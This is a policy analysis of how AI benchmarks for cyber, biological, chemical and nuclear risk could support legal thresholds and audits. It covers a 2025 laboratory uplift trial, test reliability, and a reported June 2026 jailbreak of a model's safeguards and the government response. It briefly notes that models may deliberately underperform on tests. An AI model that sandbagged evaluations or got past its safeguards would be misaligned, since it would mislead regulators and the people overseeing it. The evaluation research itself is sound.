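The gain disappeared on one task, a long virology problem for which all participants received the key scientific paper. Beginners with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference too small to mean much. Much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, though errors in the virology task's instructions make its result less reliable. Participants did no laboratory work in the study.

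### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how LLM assistance affects novices' performance in a physical laboratory. The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten or fewer participants or were much shorter.

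Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, which models how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic code.

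Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore about as consistent with model access cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters as with it more than doubling them.

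So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If access to models had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, or roughly nine people out of 77. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that size.

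The results on individual tasks suggest some benefit from models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

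Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with an AI model, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is weaker evidence than one from their preregistered method.

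Participants may have used the models poorly. Two fifths of those given models never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for joining DNA, and beginners were unlikely to notice.

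### What the trial can show about 2026 models

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about models released since. Hong and colleagues advise against using it as a worst-case estimate, because models improve, people get better at using them, and developers connect them to laboratory tools.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis of the DNA task, only 12 of the 56 people with models who had requested the correct materials succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 41%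 of them succeeded, almost twice the 21% that the original count implies.

The higher rate may be partly because the 29 people who chose correctly were also more careful at the bench. But much of the failure came from bad advice, which better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models.

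New funding may help. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in November, with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

Time is harder to find. Participants in the 2025 trial spent over 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models before the trial ended. An eight-week trial wouldn't fit into the 30 days of early access under the June executive order. A federal tester would have to rely on quicker proxies before release and use trials to check how well those proxies predict what people can do.

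### Chemistry

Chemistry has fewer public tests. None of the troubleshooting tests above covers chemical weapons, and WMDP's 408 chemistry questions have all the limits of a multiple-choice exam. Some testing is not public. The contractor Signature Science (2026) designs laboratory trials of both chemical and biological uplift, but no chemical trial as large as Hong and colleagues' seems to be public.

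A biology score can't substitute for a chemistry score, because the gap between two models can differ between the fields. In the WMDP results, Qwen3-Coder trails gpt-oss-120b by about three points in biology and seven in chemistry. The two fields still need separate tests when they are grouped, as in Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels.

Unlike a pathogen, a chemical agent can't reproduce, so the harm depends on how much an attacker makes. Obtaining controlled ingredients and handling them without being poisoned may be harder than learning the chemistry, and a written test doesn't measure the ability to do either.

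### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Public benchmarks mostly leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. WMDP has no nuclear section. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, has separate evaluations for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons. A company can't easily fill this gap, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and held by the Energy Department and its laboratories.

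The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

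After a year of this work, the NNSA and Anthropic began to develop safeguards together. The NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology may be dangerous. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates harmful conversations from legitimate ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The company tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts it had written, and the NNSA confirmed whether the results were correct, as FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* explains.

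The classifier was right 96% of the time in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). That figure doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms. Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the classifier also works well on real conversations and that it will share the approach with other developers.

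The public accounts of the partnership describe in some detail a classifier that identifies what a user is asking about. They don't give a score for how useful the model's answers are, which a capability benchmark would measure. They do show that the government can turn secret knowledge into a list of warning signs that a company can use. A federal nuclear benchmark could work in a similar way, with secret questions and a result that officials share with the developer. Anthropic has also deployed Claude at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and officials would need to keep that relationship separate from any test with legal consequences.

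A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and takes far less scientific knowledge to build than a nuclear bomb. The main barrier is probably access to the material, which a model can't supply. A high score on a radiological test would therefore indicate less danger than a high score in biology, and regulators might do more good by guarding the material than by testing models on it. Nuclear weapons also need rare material, but they are much harder to design and build, so a model's technical ability could matter more to a state that already has the material.

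### Do high proxy scores mean real danger?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They reason that most people once lacked the expertise to make such a weapon, and that models now supply much of it. The on-screen results support the first part of the argument, since beginners with models outscored experts on two difficult tests.

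The usual reply is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people can't fully put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner may still not recognize them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that some of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is spread across teams and organizations, so no single person has all of it. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, the staff had detailed instructions and samples but still took five years to succeed, and only after scientists from the original institute had come to work beside them. She also points out that most assessments stop at the design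 of an agent, though production, storage and delivery each need other skills.

Her evidence is strong for large state programmes, but it predates models that can answer questions at every step. It also concerns industrial-scale production, which a disease that spreads from person to person might not need. Revill and Jefferson found that information technology had already weakened parts of the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words.

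The 2025 trial offers evidence for both sides. More than half of the participants with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that had been thought to require a mentor. But very few in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though the organizers had supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

Working scientists seem to find a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers have the training to spot bad advice, so their experience suggests that physical work slows experts down too. It doesn't show that models are safe in expert hands, because a trained biologist may lack only one piece of knowledge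 that a model can supply. The published laboratory trials have tested beginners, not the people who may be closest to being able to do harm.

Both sides could accept using proxy tests to screen models. If a model fails at written questions and troubleshooting even after testers have tried hard to bring out its ability, it probably can't help much with a weapon. A model that scores high has useful knowledge, but a person may not be able to act on it. A high score is therefore a good reason for a closer look by experts with classified knowledge and, where time allows, a laboratory trial.

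## From a test score to a legal threshold

Larkspur, the hypothetical model, broke into 62 of 100 test networks, and the regulation set its threshold at 50. Before a regulator can impose a duty based on that result, it has to show that the test tracks real danger and measure how much the score would vary if the test were repeated. It also has to decide how hard testers should work to bring out the model's ability, what to compare the model with, and where to set the threshold.

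### Validity

A test is valid if its scores reflect the ability that legislators want to control. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of its examples is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's high score doesn't show that it can handle large ones.

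Cyber tests have a stronger claim to validity than biology tests. A simulated network covers much of an attacker's job, although no defender responds. Nobody has shown that biology scores predict what people can do with a model's help. Models help beginners outscore experts on written virology questions, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether beginners could complete the work.

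Even a valid measure of ability doesn't measure harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, connect the two with a formula. For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The risk that a model adds is the harm with the model minus the harm without it.

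Suppose criminals attack small companies 1,000 times a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The total damage is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 20%, the total rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million in damage. A benchmark gives evidence mainly about the success rate. The number of attacks also depends on who can get the model, and the damage from each success depends on the victim.

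Many attacks have several phases, and P, the chance of completing the attack, is the product of the chances of getting through each one. With five phases, P is about 8% if each has a 60% chance of success and about 33% if each has an 80% chance. A moderate gain at every phase can therefore quadruple P, which is a reason to test whole attacks as well as separate skills.

Anterola and colleagues' baseline for harm without AI is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this cost by 1% would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They describe their other cyber values as illustrative and conclude that the evidence on biology is too limited to support a number.

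### Reliability

A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. When UK AISI first ran Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only about one time in 40, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

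A later version of the model completed six of ten, twice as many. Even if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. A law that imposed a duty at a 50% success rate would treat the two versions differently based on evidence too weak to reliably distinguish them.

The formula behind the WMDP margins of error works well with hundreds of questions but badly with ten runs. If a model fails all ten, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated data and found that only Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed accurate in small samples. For three successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%, which is still too wide to be much use as a legal test.

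Showing that a model can't do something takes many more runs than showing that it can. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5.1% chance (0.95^58) of failing 58 runs in a row and a 4.8% chance of failing 59. Testers therefore need 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% success rate at 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a 1% rate.

This is affordable for software, where 59 attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $5,000 at the advertised price of Claude Opus 4.6. In a laboratory trial, each attempt takes a person several weeks. In the 2025 trial, four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence, which gives an interval of roughly 1% to 13% for the success rate. Even a trial of that size couldn't determine whether one beginner in 50 or one in ten would succeed.

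A regulation also has to specify who bears the burden of proof when a score is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Larkspur's 62 successes out of 100 have an interval of about 52% to 71%, so the model is clearly above a threshold of 50. If the threshold were 55, the professionals' score, the true rate could be on either side of it. The company would then have no duty if the government had to prove that Larkspur exceeded the threshold, but it would have one if it had to prove that Larkspur was below it. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so lawmakers can't assume that test designers will have calculated the uncertainty.

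### Elicitation

The same arithmetic shows why the number of test attempts matters. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an attacker who can try 59 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who stops after ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes and so reporting that the model is harmless.

The test conditions in a regulation should therefore match the resources a serious attacker could have. Testers should also report whether the score was still rising when they reached the limit of those resources. If it was, the score is a minimum estimate of the model's capability, and the regulator should leave a margin below the threshold.

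A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which can be hard for a model to follow. They recommend testing format-following separately and allowing retries. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case more attempts might not help.

### The reference point

Beginners with internet access score 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and experts score 22.2%. Suppose a new model scores 20%, and an open-weight model that anyone can download already scores 19%. A regulator could justify a strict duty because the new model is about four times as accurate as a beginner, or no duty because it is slightly worse than an expert and hardly better than what is already available.

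The right comparison depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. A comparison with beginners suits a rule meant to keep more people from gaining the ability to cause harm, and a comparison with experts suits a rule meant to prevent attacks that nobody can yet carry out. Comparing a model with others already in use shows whether restricting it would achieve anything.

Developers often choose the last of these and call the difference "marginal risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers use inconsistent baselines. It also describes a similar principle in European transport regulation, which keeps risk from rising by requiring each new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one.

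A rule that allowed small increases in AI capability would let them add up to a large one. Suppose a duty applies only when a model beats the best available one by more than ten points. Eight releases that each improve by five points would take the score from 20 to 60 without triggering the duty. A fixed baseline avoids this. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, compares a model with a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison. But a fixed baseline would eventually restrict models weaker than free ones, which would burden legitimate users and have little effect on attackers.

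### The cut-off and its errors

Suppose 20 models are tested and four of them are dangerous. The test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it catches 3.6 of the four dangerous models and flags 1.6 of the 16 harmless ones, so nearly a third of the flagged models are harmless. The chance of missing at least one dangerous model is 34% (1 − 0.9^4).

The share of restrictions that are mistaken depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one of the 20 were dangerous, the same test would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones on average, so about two thirds of the restrictions would be mistakes.

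A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but raises more false alarms. Suppose it raises detection from 90% to 98% and false alarms from 10% to 30%. With four dangerous models among the 20, expected misses fall by 0.32 and expected false alarms rise by 3.2, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. A pandemic would clearly be that much worse than a few weeks' delay, but a flaw that attackers could find with other tools might not be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ in how much of each kind of error they will tolerate when a threshold decides which companies face audits.

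A regulator can also change what happens after a high score. A bright-line rule imposes the duty automatically. In another design, a high score triggers an expert review, and a third design combines several tests. The table uses the same 20 models and assumes that every test without a lower cut-off has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, that reviewers are right 90% of the time, and that errors are independent.

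| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 4 | Harmless models restricted, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One test, bright line | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| One test, lower cut-off | 0.08 | 4.80 |
| Either of two tests | 0.04 | 3.04 |
| Both of two tests | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Two of three tests | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Lower cut-off, then expert review | 0.47 | 0.48 |

A bright line treats competitors alike and lets a company know in advance how it will be treated, but it leaves no way to correct a misleading score. Expert review can correct false alarms but can't catch dangerous models that the test has cleared, so it works best with a low cut-off. In this example, the experts would have to review nearly nine of the 20 models, and companies would be less certain of the outcome.

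Requiring two of three tests to agree looks best in the table, but only because the table assumes that their errors are independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, but not because the tests share a flaw. Three sets of written virology questions would all leave out hands-on skill and could all flag the same harmless model. A combination of written questions, a troubleshooting task and a laboratory trial would be better.

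Nobody knows the tests' real error rates, because measuring them would require a set of models that experts agree are dangerous, and none exists. Doctors can check a medical test against patients whose disease they have confirmed by other means. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint uses the term "severe risk" in several provisions without defining it. Until a law or regulator defines what counts as a dangerous model, testers can't estimate how many they miss.

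Company thresholds don't provide ready-made numbers for a legal threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one threshold for AI research in a framework it reviewed was quite precise, while the others had no quantitative cut-off. A phrase such as "significantly help" must be defined as a score on a particular test before two laboratories can apply it the same way.

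### The bare model or the model with its safeguards

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, while testing it with them shows what a customer could do. The results can be very different. The test without safeguards is the better basis for deciding how well a company must guard its weights and whether it needs strong safeguards at all. The test with safeguards then shows whether they work. For an open-weight model, only the test without safeguards is a safe guide, because users can remove them.

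Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm a model adds by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access and potentially more than 1 for open weights. If public access would add $200 million of harm a year, a factor of 0.1 for vetted customers would reduce that to $20 million, and a factor of 3 for open weights would raise it to $600 million. The factors of 0.1 and 3 are invented for this example, and Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on this point.

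### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models out of use over a reported failure of safeguards, without an agreed way to measure how serious the failure was. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, so a test without safeguards would give them the same score. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

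Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was narrow. A senior official later called export controls "a last resort".

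The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

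The two sides judged severity by different standards. The government was concerned that someone could get past the safeguards of a model with exceptional hacking ability, while Anthropic argued that the technique gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack.

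Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic on this point. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The same article shows why officials might have been nervous. Senator Warner said at a hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's tool had broken into almost all the government's classified systems within hours. An official later said that the model had identified weaknesses within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time.

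On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The quoted passages include no score or standard. Semafor also reports that officials had worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, so the jailbreak may not have been their only concern.

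The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his second letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to address security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If one attempt in 100 got through, a user who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. However, Anthropic says any information that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

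Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought highly of safeguards whose reported weakness had led another part of the government to act. The classified benchmark under the June executive order would not have settled the dispute even if it had been ready, because it measures a model's cyber ability rather than how serious a bypass of its safeguards is.

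Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, then began work on a severity scale. Anthropic's early draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other criteria. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0. The draft uses the reference point Anthropic had argued for, existing tools, so a jailbreak's level can fall because other models have improved.

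CNAS instead proposes that CAISI and the NSA have a standing process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying it on other models and judging its severity. This might still have led to a short suspension during testing, but officials could have compared Fable 5 with older models before deciding how long to keep it offline.

### A checklist for maturity

A benchmark is mature enough to support a legal duty if it meets six requirements. Its scores track real ability (validity), and repeated tests agree closely enough to place a model above or below the cut-off (reliability). The best current models score well below the maximum, and developers can't train on the test items. A second laboratory can run the test and get a similar result. Finally, a published procedure sets out who may change the tasks or the cut-off, when, and on what evidence.

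| Requirement | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | No public test | No public test |
| Reliability | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Room above current models | Partly | Partly | Unclear | – | – |
| Protected items | Partly | Not for WMDP | Not for WMDP | – | – |
| Second laboratory | Partly | No | No | – | – |
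| Revision procedure | Partly | No | No | – | – |

Cyber benchmarks come closest to supporting a legal threshold. Large sets of hacking challenges give fairly steady scores, but ten runs on a simulated network do not. OpenAI's two Astra models solved UK AISI's hardest network in every completed run, while the top level of Irregular's suite remains unsolved. UK AISI and Irregular both found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Their agreement supports the finding but isn't a replication, because they used different tests. The White House's June order sets no public procedure for changing the classified cyber benchmark.

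Biology has many more tests than the other CBRN fields, and some of the written ones have enough questions to give a precise score. Evidence linking scores to laboratory success is missing. Current models score well below the maximum on LabBench, but it covers drug discovery and genomics rather than weapons. For now, a biology score can justify an expert review but not an automatic restriction.

Chemistry has little public testing beyond WMDP, and there are no public benchmarks for radiological or nuclear weapons. The government may have secret benchmarks. Secrecy would protect the test questions, but a second laboratory with the right clearances would still need to repeat the results before a company could reasonably be penalized over them.

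## Why audits are delayed until benchmarks are ready

Of the five fields, only cyber has benchmarks close to supporting a legal threshold, so a law passed in 2027 would probably take effect before most of the tests it needs are ready. Congress could start outside reviews with unfinished tests or postpone the reviews until the tests are ready. The FRONTIER Act would start compliance audits on a fixed date but postpone adequacy assessments until suitable assessors exist. OpenAI would postpone government testing until CAISI can handle it, while Anthropic would start independent reviews within six months.

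### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the developer of a model called Larkspur has promised in its safety framework to test each new model's cyber ability and to restrict access to any model that outscores professional penetration testers. To check whether the developer kept that promise, an auditor needs only the framework, the test records and the customer files. If Larkspur scored 62 and the professionals scored 55, the auditor checks whether access is restricted and reports the finding. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether 55 was a sensible threshold.

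Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Vague promises in the framework make this difficult, because the auditor has to define a word such as "significant" or accept the company's definition. Auditors must also follow generally accepted methods under the bill, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that common standards for auditing frontier AI do not yet exist.

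An assessor has to decide whether the promise itself was good enough, and a mature benchmark would help. Some weaknesses are obvious without one. An assessor who uses forged papers to get an account, or finds the model's weights on a poorly protected server, can report the problem whatever Larkspur's score. The benchmark matters most when the safeguards work as designed and the assessor has to judge whether they are strong enough for this model.

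Anthropic's proposed review is less demanding than a full adequacy assessment. The evaluator would judge whether the reasoning in the developer's risk report is sound, whether the redactions are justified, and whether the developer has estimated the risk correctly. This takes expertise but no pass mark, so it can begin before benchmarks are mature. But if two evaluators disagreed about the same developer, a regulator would have no common standard for deciding between them.

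### When each duty would begin

| Law or proposal | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules on frameworks, IVO licences and model changes | Within 180 days of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework and yearly compliance audit | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer becomes "large", if later |
| FRONTIER Act | Adequacy assessment by an IVO | One year after the first licence for an IVO with room for a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes "very large", if later |
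| Anthropic's framework | Review by an independent evaluator | Within six months of enactment |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yearly compliance audit | No date given |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluation before release | Once CAISI has the expertise and capacity |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit | 2028 |

None of these makes audits wait until the government has published a benchmark. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must approve an IVO's benchmarks before licensing the IVO. If the Under Secretary thought no existing benchmark was good enough, they would grant no licences, and no developer would have to undergo an assessment. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for granting the first licence.

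The bill's duties could fall due far apart. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Suppose a new version with the same deadlines became law on 1 July 2027. The federal rules would be due by 28 December 2027, and the frameworks and compliance audits by 1 July 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO on 1 April 2028, very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one. The first assessment report could then arrive as late as October 2029, more than two years after the law passed.

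The first compliance audit might also reveal little. A developer must publish its framework and hire its auditor by the same date, so the auditor could start work on a framework that is one day old. Companies that already follow a similar framework under California's law would have older records, but an auditor might need another year to learn whether a company keeps a new promise.

In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall, founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, praised the sponsors for tightening the bill's deadlines between the June draft and the July version. But a tight deadline for hiring an IVO does little good if the Under Secretary can postpone the event that triggers it.

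OpenAI's condition is even less definite. The blueprint doesn't specify how much expertise or capacity CAISI would need, or which official would certify that it had enough. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new responsibilities gradually, as it gets the staff, money and equipment to carry them out, which would protect a young agency from taking on more than it can manage. But if Congress never funded CAISI properly, the testing requirement would never take effect.

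### The shortage of assessors

Even with good benchmarks, somebody has to run the tests and interpret the results. The Institute for Security and Technology says the pool of outsiders qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". Anthropic agrees that independent evaluation is immature. The FRONTIER Act would shrink the pool further, because an IVO must show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, and many people with the skill have worked in it.

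The amount of work is modest. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If all five were "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would have to produce at least ten assessment reports a year. If each report took a team of eight specialists four months, four teams (32 people) could do all of them. But together those people would need to cover virology, network attacks, model training and corporate controls, and none could have a disqualifying tie to the companies they assessed.

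The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. It compares the private model with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, which relies on outside assessors because there are too many services for officials to check. With only five developers to assess, government assessors might start sooner. They would also work closer to classified information and wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they assess, but they would still be hard to hire. Anthropic also accepts that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or replace private ones.

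Under the FRONTIER Act, a single IVO licence starts the compliance period for every very large developer, so a shortage of IVOs could leave some developers unable to comply. Suppose the first IVO has room for two clients and no other organization gets a licence within the year. Two of the five developers hire it, and the other three break the law and face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill makes no exception for a developer that can't find an assessor. The Justice Department might decline to sue, but participating state attorneys general could still do so. A cautious Under Secretary might therefore hold back the first licence until several applicants were ready, which would postpone assessments for everyone.

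The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to new ones. These reports would reveal a shortage but wouldn't change any deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI propose more direct remedies. Anthropic suggests government money or an industry-wide fund, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. OpenAI would let CAISI give grants to new assessment organizations, but the FRONTIER Act includes no such grants.

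### The case for waiting

While benchmarks are immature, an assessment's result could depend on which assessor a company hired. An IVO's referral can lead the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model, so a developer could lose weeks of sales because its assessor preferred a test that later proved misleading.

Early audits could also give false assurance. Within 30 days of receiving its audit report, a large developer would have to publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. Customers might take a finding of substantial compliance to mean the model is safe, when it means only that the company did most of what it had promised. This mistake would favour companies with weak frameworks, since those are easier to comply with.

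A shortage of assessors makes both problems worse. If Congress required every developer to hire an assessor before there were enough good ones, inexperienced firms would get some of the work, and their early mistakes could damage trust in later, better assessments.

### The case against waiting

If the audit requirement takes effect only when the tests are ready, nobody has a deadline. Developers would benefit from each delay, and under OpenAI's blueprint they would help CAISI develop some of the methods. They could slow the work even in good faith, because experts can always find something to improve in a draft benchmark. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a similar delay in cybersecurity. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents count.

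Models also improve while officials wait for a benchmark. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year. A test that was nearly ready at the start of the year might be too easy by the end, so officials who insisted on a finished benchmark could keep waiting indefinitely.

Reviews can also improve the tests. Assessors would probably find faults in their own methods by using them, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy. The FRONTIER Act requires compliance auditors to describe their methods in their reports, which would let other auditors copy or criticize those methods. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding. Enough of these checks would show how often two assessors agree about the same model, and regulators need that evidence before they can rely on a benchmark.

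The reasons for waiting are much stronger for automatic penalties based on a score than for the reviews themselves. Anthropic suggests that policymakers could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit the choice as evaluators gain experience. For the first year or two, assessors might publish opinions that trigger no automatic restrictions, while the government keeps its emergency power over models that pose an imminent danger. Developers would still be reviewed, but the damage from a bad test would be limited.

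### Three ways to set the start date

Congress could set a fixed date for adequacy assessments, delay them until an agency certifies the benchmark, or set a fixed date and name a fallback standard in case the benchmark is late. FRONTIER Act compliance audits and Anthropic's reviews have fixed dates. The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments work much like the second option, but they wait for the first licence instead of a certified benchmark.

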